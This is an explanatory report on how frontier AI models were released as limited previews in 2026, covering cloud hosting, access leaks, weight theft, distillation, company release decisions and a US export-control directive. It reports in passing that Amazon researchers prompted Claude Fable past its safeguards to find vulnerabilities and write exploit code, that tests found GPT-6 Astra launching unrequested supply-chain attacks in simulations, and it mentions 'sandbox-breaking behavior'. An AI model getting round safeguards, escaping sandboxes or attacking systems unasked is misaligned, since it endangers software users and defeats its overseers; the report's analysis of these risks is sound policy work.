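# Limited previews of frontier AI models: who gets access, how cloud hosting protects it, and how it leaks

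## What a limited preview is and what it protects

In a limited preview, only customers the developer has approved can use an AI model, whereas a general release is open to anyone who accepts the terms and pays. Since April 2026, AI developers have released some of their most capable models as limited previews, mainly because abilities that help a security team find holes in its own software would also help an attacker. Many of these models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so several companies share responsibility for preventing unauthorised access.

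### Weights, requests and safeguards

A language model is stored as a set of very large files of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model produces useful text, and the finished numbers are called its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI" and likens them to a developer's crown jewels. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer. Getting that hardware is a serious obstacle for a private person, but much less of one for a company or a state.

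A customer of a hosted model never receives the model's files. Instead, the customer's program sends a request over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The request contains the customer's text (the prompt), the name of the model, a cap on the length of the answer, and a credential that ties the request to an account. The service checks the credential and the account's permissions, runs the prompt through the model and returns the answer. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes one such route, for customers who reach Claude models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The customer either signs each request with AWS credentials or attaches an API key, a secret string that works like a password. Temporary keys expire after 12 hours at most. A restricted model also has an allow-list of accounts that may call it. These checks apply to the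 account and cannot establish who is using it.

A cloud host runs another company's model in its own data centres and sells access to it. Amazon's service for this is Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns one "model deployment account" for each developer in each region where Bedrock operates. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software for running it into that account, which the developer cannot access. So the weights of a model on Bedrock sit on machines that the developer does not control. Other arrangements divide the work differently. On Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon handles login and billing while Anthropic runs the model. On Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, the model runs in Microsoft's cloud, but Anthropic operates it and processes the data.

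Safeguards are measures that detect and block dangerous requests. Most depend on classifiers, programs that judge whether a prompt or an answer falls into a forbidden category. When a classifier flags something, the system can block the answer, and the flag can also lead to human review. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, for two of Anthropic's generally released models, AWS can keep all traffic for up to 30 days and have its staff review what the classifiers flag.

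Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from late 2026, shows how much difference safeguards make to a product. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public can buy Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while Mythos is available only to vetted organisations. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards took effect. The two products therefore perform almost the same for most work. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic gives only the Mythos score (89.6% on rediscovering known software vulnerabilities), so the size of the gap in the field that matters most is unknown.

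### The range of release choices

Researchers had worked out most of this vocabulary before any developer had a model like Mythos to sell. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges five years of published systems on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple web page or chat window, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open, with training data and all other components included. The developer of a hosted, API or downloadable system decides separately whether to gate it, that is, whether to choose its users or open it to the public.

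Developers of the most capable models now choose among four positions on that scale. They can keep a model for internal use, so that outsiders cannot misuse or examine it and the public may not know it exists. They can open a limited preview, which Solaiman calls gated API access. They can sell the model to everyone with safeguards switched on. Finally, they can publish the weights, after which users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the files.

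Each step towards openness makes outside research and auditing easier but control harder. A limited preview allows much less outside scrutiny than an open release. It also lets a private company decide who deserves a powerful tool, so Solaiman lists concentration of power among the drawbacks of gating. She also acknowledges that approved users can share their screens or credentials, and that a developer can't fully monitor whether they do. She still thinks gating is worthwhile because it makes sharing harder, even where it can't prevent it.

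The argument for lending out a model while keeping its files comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). A model's files are information, but they are also a tool when run on the right computer. A developer who hands over the information can't take it back if the model proves more dangerous than expected, and can't stop the recipient from passing it on. Nor can the developer release a partial version of the files that permits only good uses. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was useless to people without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use it fully. A developer who lends the tool instead can limit how people use it and withdraw access later, much like the issuer of a keycard that opens only certain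 rooms.

Structured access, as Shevlane defines it, needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, through either software or procedures. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet users and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building another one without the restrictions. Use controls achieve little without them, since anyone who can retrain a model can train the refusals away. For use controls, Anthropic relies on software restrictions with Fable and mainly on customer vetting with Mythos, and both products depend on nobody else getting the weights.

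Shevlane responds to the objection that restricting access centralises power in the hands of developers. He argues that open release lets each user run a model but gives them no say over what others do with it, and that the people who gain most from free access to a technology are often those who already have money and authority. For the public to have a say, governments or independent bodies must set the rules for access. This is a fair reply to the claim that publishing weights is democratic, but until such a body exists to hear complaints, it does little for a customer whom a developer has refused.

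### Who can see or touch what

Four parties are involved with a restricted model. The developer holds the weights and decides who goes on the allow-list. On its own API, it also receives every prompt and answer, and Anthropic by default requires customers of its Mythos models to let it keep them for 30 days. On Bedrock, the developer as a general rule sees none of this traffic. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, is an exception. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* documentation requires the customer to agree to share data with the developer. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that under this arrangement at launch, prompts and answers went to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people read them. Elsewhere in its documentation, AWS labels this arrangement "legacy" and describes another in which only AWS staff do the reviewing.

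The cloud host's access to the model and its traffic depends on the contract. On Bedrock, the host runs the model, so the weights are on its machines and customers' traffic passes through them. Where the host only handles login and billing, it knows which customers are calling the model and how much they use it.

The customer sees its own prompts and the model's answers, but never the weights. It also holds the account credentials, so it is partly responsible for keeping access restricted. AWS makes customers responsible for protecting their credentials, and recommends a second login factor for every account and only the permissions each employee needs for the job. An approved bank with ten thousand staff and careless key management can give far more people access than its single entry on the allow-list suggests.

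Contractors are the people and firms that a developer pays to do part of its work, such as testing. They reach the models through a vendor environment, a system that the developer sets up or authorises for that purpose. Like an API, this system can let contractors use the running model without giving them the weights. What else they can see depends on how the developer built it. Because contractors get access without being customers, customer vetting may not cover them.

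### Three ways to lose control

A developer can lose control of a restricted model in three ways, each of which does a different kind of damage. In an access leak, people without approval use the running model, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. In weight theft, an outsider or an insider copies the model's weight files. In distillation, someone trains another model on the restricted model's answers to give it some of the same abilities.

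| Loss | What the outsider gains | Do safeguards still apply? | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access leak | Use of the running model, for as long as the access lasts | Yes, those that cover the account in use | Largely: it can cut off the access, but not take back answers already given |
| Weight theft | The complete model, to run and alter at will | No | No |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | No, only those that the new model's maker adds | No: it can close the account, but the new model remains |

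The "yes" in the top row is weaker than it looks because approved customers of a limited preview get abilities that the public version blocks, and an intruder on an approved account gets them too. The developer can then only monitor the account and shut it down.

In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. The leak disrupted only Stability AI's schedule, because the company already planned to publish the weights, but a developer that never intends to publish would lose far more.

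Approved customers can distill a model without breaking in, by collecting the outputs they pay for and training another model on them. Shevlane discusses this as "model stealing" and suggests a quota on queries, which slows the collection but also limits heavy users with honest purposes.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI tried both halves of this approach years earlier. In 2019 it released GPT-2, a text generator, in four sizes, measured in parameters (for practical purposes, the weights): 124 million in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) attributes the delay to fear of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. In the meantime, four research organisations studied the larger models under a legal agreement or through a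 secure interface. At Cornell University, readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders had begun to replicate the model by then, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated actors could do so whatever OpenAI decided. Shevlane doesn't count GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI released every size as files it could no longer control.

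OpenAI (2020) kept GPT-3's model files and, on 11 June 2020, opened an API to approved applicants only. It gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, smaller companies couldn't afford to run so large a model themselves, and OpenAI could adjust access through an API if harmful uses turned up. OpenAI reviewed each customer's app before it went live and cut off uses such as spam and harassment. By September, OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of requests for access. OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, crediting progress with safeguards.

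The restricted releases of 2026 take the same form as the GPT-3 release, but much else has changed. In 2020 OpenAI was worried about text generated in bulk, whereas the Mythos models can find and exploit flaws in software that millions of people depend on. Customers used GPT-3 through OpenAI's own interface, but a restricted model may now also be sold through three outside clouds. OpenAI moved GPT-3 as a whole from restricted to general access, while Anthropic sells one underlying model in both forms at the same time. Anthropic also runs standing programs through which security teams and life scientists can apply for abilities it withholds from everyone else.

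The best documented of these releases began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave a selected group of defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations. All of them could use the model through Anthropic's API, Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. On Bedrock, the model ran in a single region for an initial allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its...* that Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted to offer models of the same class widely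 once new safeguards were ready.

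## How developers choose between general release and a limited preview

A developer deciding how to release a powerful model first tests what it can do. It compares the results with the danger thresholds in its own safety framework, then judges whether its safeguards would hold if anyone could buy the model. It also has to consider what rivals already sell, how much computing hardware it can spare and how much revenue it would lose by limiting access. Developers publish a lot about tests and thresholds and less about safeguards. Google lists rivals' models as a factor in its written policy. Developers seldom cite hardware or revenue as reasons, so outsiders have to infer their influence from prices, timing and customer numbers.

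### Capability tests

Testing starts well before launch. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs during training suggested the model was unusually strong. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the limited preview opened.

Some of the tests had become too easy to be useful. Cybench is a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic ran, on each of ten attempts. CyberGym is closer to real work because the model has to reproduce a known flaw in an open-source program from a description. Mythos Preview succeeded on the first attempt in 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's most capable model.

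Building an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw, is harder than finding the flaw. To test this skill, Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered in the Firefox 147 browser. The model had to turn them into an exploit that could read a secret and copy it to another folder, with five attempts per group, or 250 in all. It reliably picked out the most useful flaws and used four different ones to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. These results don't show that the model could break into an up-to-date browser, because Anthropic ran the test without the sandbox that normally isolates the browser's processes, and Firefox 148 had already fixed the flaws.

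Outside testers, whom Anthropic doesn't name, tried an early version of the model on simulated company networks. It completed an attack that no other frontier model had completed and that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. The testers concluded that the model could, by itself, attack at least small company networks with weak security and no active defenders.

Anthropic says it based the release decision on what the model did to real software. With little human guidance, Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and browsers. Outsiders can't easily check such findings right away, because publishing the details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

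### Safety thresholds

A safety framework is a company's own written policy for handling severe risks. It defines levels of ability at which a model could contribute to serious harm and commits the company to certain steps when a model reaches one.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI research. Before a new frontier model's first outside release, Google's staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close it is to a level. If the model passes an alert threshold, they study the risk more closely and draw up a response plan. Google can still sell a model that has reached a level for misuse if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable and that the weights are well enough protected.

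Google also makes an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. It can skip the full capability assessment for these releases if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk, so a small limited preview can begin with less testing than a general release needs.

Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, according to a footnote in the system card. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low under the policy. It could not be confident whether the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it applied strong classifiers in that area. It judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, which concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and that the risk from such weapons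 would have stayed low even under general release.

The system card covers hacking ability, the main reason for the restriction, in its own chapter, separate from the evaluations under the policy. Anthropic restricted the model in April at its own discretion, and the policy presumably would have allowed a general release.

OpenAI's ratings don't determine how it releases a model either. It put GPT-5.3-Codex on the market in February 2026, even though this was the first model it had classified as high-capability for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, as Nolan reported. In practice, crossing a threshold obliges a developer to add protection, but its managers still choose between a limited preview and a general release with safeguards.

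### Safeguards and rivals

Cybersecurity safeguards are hard to design because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests. Anthropic sorts the requests it monitors into prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm; high-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit; and ordinary dual uses, such as looking for flaws. For Mythos Preview, its classifiers monitored all three but blocked none, so that approved defenders could work freely. In generally released models with strong hacking skills, Anthropic planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones. These blocks would also stop a security team from building an exploit to prove that a flaw in its own product is serious.

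Rivals' products can weaken the case for restricting a model. When Google weighs the remaining risk of a release, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This is sensible for a single decision, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Google partly acknowledges this problem, saying that some protections are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

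A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use the same comparison to argue for a limited preview. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos and could release them without adequate safeguards. Defenders therefore had limited time to fix their software. By this reasoning, restricting access loses much of its value once anyone can get a comparable model elsewhere.

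### Anthropic: from Mythos Preview to Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic said it was withholding the model mainly because of its security skills. It approved roughly 50 organisations that maintain important software and restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists prices of $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for 800 billion output tokens at those prices, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

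The restriction also kept many harmless abilities off the market. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI* describes Mythos as a model fine-tuned for security work, but Anthropic says it is a general-purpose model whose hacking skill follows from its ability to understand and change complex software. If Anthropic is right, withholding the model from attackers also meant withholding the company's best programming assistant from everyone else.

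Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. To prepare for selling later models of the same class, it intended to first test and improve new safeguards on a forthcoming, less dangerous Opus model, according to a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted. Willison, who had no access because he was not a partner, found the security risks credible and thought it reasonable to delay general release to give trusted teams extra time.

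On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending the program to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that general release would require safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had them yet.

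Even so, Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale later that month. It released one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* described Fable's safeguards as conservative, which probably explains how Anthropic could release it so soon. Anthropic appears to have settled for strong but imprecise safeguards, accepting that they would block many legitimate requests. Security teams that the safeguards hampered needed approval to use Mythos. A US export-control directive soon suspended access to both products, and Anthropic restored access in stages.

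When Fable's classifiers flag a request, the customer usually still gets an answer, but from a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that most of the company's applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5. Customers who use Fable through the API have to set up this fallback themselves. With the fallback, a false alarm does less harm, since a student with an innocent biology question gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. But it is little help to a security team that needs the stronger model's abilities.

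Anthropic released version 5.2 of both products in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Fable 5.2 blocked requests about 55% less often than its predecessor in Anthropic's early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology. If those two categories accounted for all the blocks, about three-quarters of the predecessor's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but the drop in blocks alone doesn't show this, because looser classifiers would also block fewer requests.

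Fable's price fell from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 now costs the same as Fable, and both are 68% cheaper than Mythos Preview was in April.

By version 5.2, Anthropic was restricting particular abilities as well as particular models. Approved security teams could unlock advanced cyber abilities on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test, compared with 78.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was therefore selling a model widely whose abilities matched those of one available only to vetted users, and relying on safeguards to contain them.

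It also shares some of the benefit without giving customers unrestricted use of Mythos. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and tracks whether staff have fixed them, now runs on Mythos 5.2. Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification program.

### OpenAI: a separate security version, then Astra

In spring 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its flagship model adapted for defensive work, and expanded its Trusted Access program for security users at the same time, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Ordinary customers kept the standard model, which was already on sale, so restricting the security version deprived them of much less than Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview altogether.

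GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because the main model itself had dangerous abilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the framework's level above High. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and explained its preparations in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity. On 3 September, it began giving access to a limited set of organisations.

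In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that paying ChatGPT users and customers of its API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock would get access over the coming days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. OpenAI plans to expand access and offer less restrictive safeguards through a program called Daybreak.

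OpenAI gave Astra the highest cyber rating it had ever given a model, but this delayed the public release only briefly. The rating's main lasting effect was to divide Astra's users by what they could ask the model to do, much as Anthropic had divided Fable's users from those of Mythos. OpenAI also seems to have kept making separate security versions, since Anthropic's comparison table for version 5.2 includes a "GPT-6 Cyber". That model scored 61% on a test of attack scenarios and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the two companies' models were tested on different tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of which is more dangerous.

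### Google: a two-week restriction

Google had also begun with a specialised model. On 21 July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a limited pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners, who would use it through CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws in code. In September, Google launched an ongoing scheme, the Fairwind Program, with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026), a Google vice president for security, said in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that early access would give defenders an "adaptation window" before attackers could exploit the new abilities. Flynn put the number of partners at more than 650, far more than Anthropic's program had.

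On 30 September, Google announced that Fairwind defenders would be the first to get Gemini 4 Argon, its new general-purpose flagship. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that these defenders and Google's own teams would receive a version without cyber guardrails. Google said it needed to release such abilities in phases and was still adjusting the safeguards with feedback from early testers. It was also strengthening protections to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access.

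The terms allow only approved organisations' own security teams to use the model, and only for defensive and academic research purposes. Partners may not share or resell access, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* noted that Google gave no public release date at the announcement.

Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Google released Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Google also said it would admit hundreds more partners to Fairwind, whose version still has no cyber guardrails. Argon's introductory price is $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and both prices double after 30 November.

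The restricted phase lasted only two weeks, which is little time to repair software, so it may have done more to help Google finish its safeguards than to protect the public. CNA describes the launch as an attempt to regain ground after months of delays, which would be a strong commercial reason to move fast. Rivals' products may also have made the decision easier. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on a composite index of AI tests. By Google's own criterion, a public rival at that level could have lowered the extra risk of releasing Argon, though this is an inference from the timing and the framework.

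| Model and date | Who got access first | Channel | Stated reason | When access widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | About 50 organisations | Anthropic's API and three outside clouds | Its security skills could also help attackers | About 150 more organisations announced on 2 June; no general release planned |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Selected partners | Amazon Bedrock, among others | Risk of misuse in cybersecurity and biology | The same model with safeguards went on general sale at once as Fable 5 |
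| GPT-5.4-Cyber, spring 2026 | Security users | OpenAI's Trusted Access program | Intended for defensive work | OpenAI expanded the program at launch |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, 21 July 2026 | Governments and trusted partners | CodeMender | Its skills could also help attackers | Over 650 partners by 2 September, with a newer model |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | A limited set of organisations | OpenAI's own services, Azure and Bedrock | Critical rating for cybersecurity | Public access due within days, with advanced cyber requests refused |
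| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026 | Vetted defenders and Google's own teams | Fairwind Program | Phased release while Google adjusted safeguards | 13 October, with cyber guardrails |

### Publicity or scarce hardware?

Sceptics have suggested other motives, especially for the Mythos Preview decision. One is publicity, since claiming that a product is too powerful to sell can be very effective advertising. The other is a shortage of computing hardware. A company without enough hardware to serve everyone could limit access to a few customers while it built more capacity, and present the limit as caution.

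The publicity charge was circulating within weeks of the launch. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026), an AFP report, says that Anthropic had faced accusations of overhyping its technology while competing fiercely with OpenAI. It doesn't name the accusers or give their evidence. Some circumstantial evidence supports the accusations. In March, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post that called Mythos far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. After Fortune reported on the model, shares in several security companies fell by between 5% and 11%, according to Nolan. Two of those companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, later became launch partners. Warnings about the model plainly attracted attention, and with access so limited, few outsiders could check them.

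Test results are strong evidence against the charge that Anthropic invented the danger. Anthropic reported that outside testers, whom it did not name, saw the model complete a network attack that no other model had managed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no models, has since examined later models of this kind, including the one behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that the Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers off. The Institute found that in simulations Astra carried out supply-chain attacks nobody had asked for, and did so far more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests don't verify every claim Anthropic made in April, but they make it hard to dismiss the whole class of risk as marketing.

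However, tests can't show that Anthropic was indifferent to publicity, since a company can believe a danger is real and also enjoy the attention it gets for warning about it. OpenAI and Google both had reason to play down a competitor's claims, yet both later restricted their own models in a similar way. They may have found the same risk in their own tests, or they may have noticed how well the announcement worked for Anthropic.

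The hardware explanation is more plausible for April than for later in the year. At $25 and $125 per million tokens, Mythos Preview cost about three times as much as version 5.2 does now, which would fit a model that was expensive to run. Fifty customers limited to security work also need much less capacity than the public would. And Anthropic said it withheld the model "largely" because of its cyber abilities, so it may have had other reasons too. The $100 million in credits counts somewhat against the theory, because a company short of hardware would be more likely to sell its capacity than give it away. But the credits were capped, and even using all of them might have taken only a small part of the capacity a general release would need.

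A shortage of computing capacity can't explain why Mythos stayed restricted after June. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model and have the same price at version 5.2, so serving a Mythos customer should take about as much hardware as serving a Fable customer. Anthropic was willing to sell that capacity to anyone as long as the safeguards were on. Google opened Argon to the public at half its normal price, which a company trying to limit demand would be unlikely to do.

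The form of the later restrictions also fits the stated reason, safety, better than it fits a hardware shortage. All three developers sold their flagship models widely while restricting help with hacking, and Anthropic also restricted help with most biology research. A company short of hardware would instead raise prices, limit how much each customer could use or put people on a waiting list. This doesn't settle why Anthropic kept the number of customers small in the two months between the launch of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, because safety and a hardware shortage would both have led it to do so. Figures for its spare computing capacity that spring could show how much the shortage mattered.

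## When a government decides who may use a model

For about five weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government helped decide who could use the most capable American models. This began with a voluntary review scheme on 2 June. Ten days later, the government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. On 26 June, officials let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol for about 20 government-approved customers.

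### The executive order of 2 June

An earlier draft of President Trump's executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, mentions reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and other technology leaders had called the president beforehand.

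The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves the main decision, which models count as "covered frontier models", to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The decision depends on classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

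Under the order, the 30 days come before release "to other trusted partners", which is earlier than the public release that news reports often mention. A developer that followed the whole procedure would show the model to the government, then open a limited preview for customers it had chosen together with officials, and then sell it to the public.

The order also bars using this scheme as authority to require a licence for developing or releasing a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that this clause doesn't cover export controls, and that a model the NSA has designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for them. Commerce soon used its export control power, before any designation process existed.

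### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a US government directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the directive a misunderstanding, but the company complied and disabled both models for all customers that day. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

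An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. The Commerce Department usually sets such controls by publishing a rule, but it can also use an "is-informed letter" to notify a single company that it needs a licence for particular transactions, as it did with Anthropic.

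*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two powers Commerce relied on in the letter. One, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence for an item when the risk of it reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia is unacceptable.

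Mayer Brown found little precedent for applying either power to a hosted model. An earlier rule covered model weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive, and the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it. Commerce had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. The letter's reach was also new, because the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries but Commerce applied the licence requirement to every foreigner.

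Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, challenged the directive in court. It argues, among other things, that Commerce exceeded its legal authority.

The plaintiff's situation also shows why a nationality rule is hard to apply to a hosted model. One company account may serve thousands of employees of many nationalities. Blocking foreign internet addresses would cut off Americans abroad and miss foreigners living in the United States. Many customers build the model into their own products, so the person typing the question may have no relationship with Anthropic. When the model runs on another company's cloud, the developer may know even less about its users. Anthropic could have asked every customer to document every user's nationality, but there was no time to do so because the order was already in force that Friday evening.

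### Amazon's research and the dispute over the evidence

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. Most of what outsiders know about their work comes from Anthropic. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and has invested in the company, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

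Anthropic's account became less flattering over time. On 12 June it described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It did not mention the exploit code until 30 June.

By then Anthropic had repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker only what models already on the market could provide. Anthropic had a great deal of revenue at stake in that conclusion, so outside opinions matter.

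Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. He found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. He added that if the administration wanted to beat China in AI, this was about the dumbest thing it could do. Stamos works for an AI security company and may have commercial interests, but a broad group of security experts also criticized the action.

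By Anthropic's account, the administration's directive gave no details of the security concern, and officials presented their evidence only verbally. Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had built a cyber weapon, which alarmed everyone. Sacks thought there was "some truth" in the warning.

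Anthropic's own statements provide a stronger case for the directive. Fable's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and the hacking skills of Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. Anthropic also says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses. An official who heard of a working bypass three days after launch could not know how much further it might go. The government could later undo a suspension, but not a successful attack on a power grid. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the public record gives some factual support to the worry about foreign military intelligence.

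That would justify a pause of a few days while experts checked the report. It is a weaker justification for the 18 days that the controls lasted, because running the same prompts on other models is quick. It also doesn't explain why the controls focused on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass and a foreign one could have used Kimi instead.

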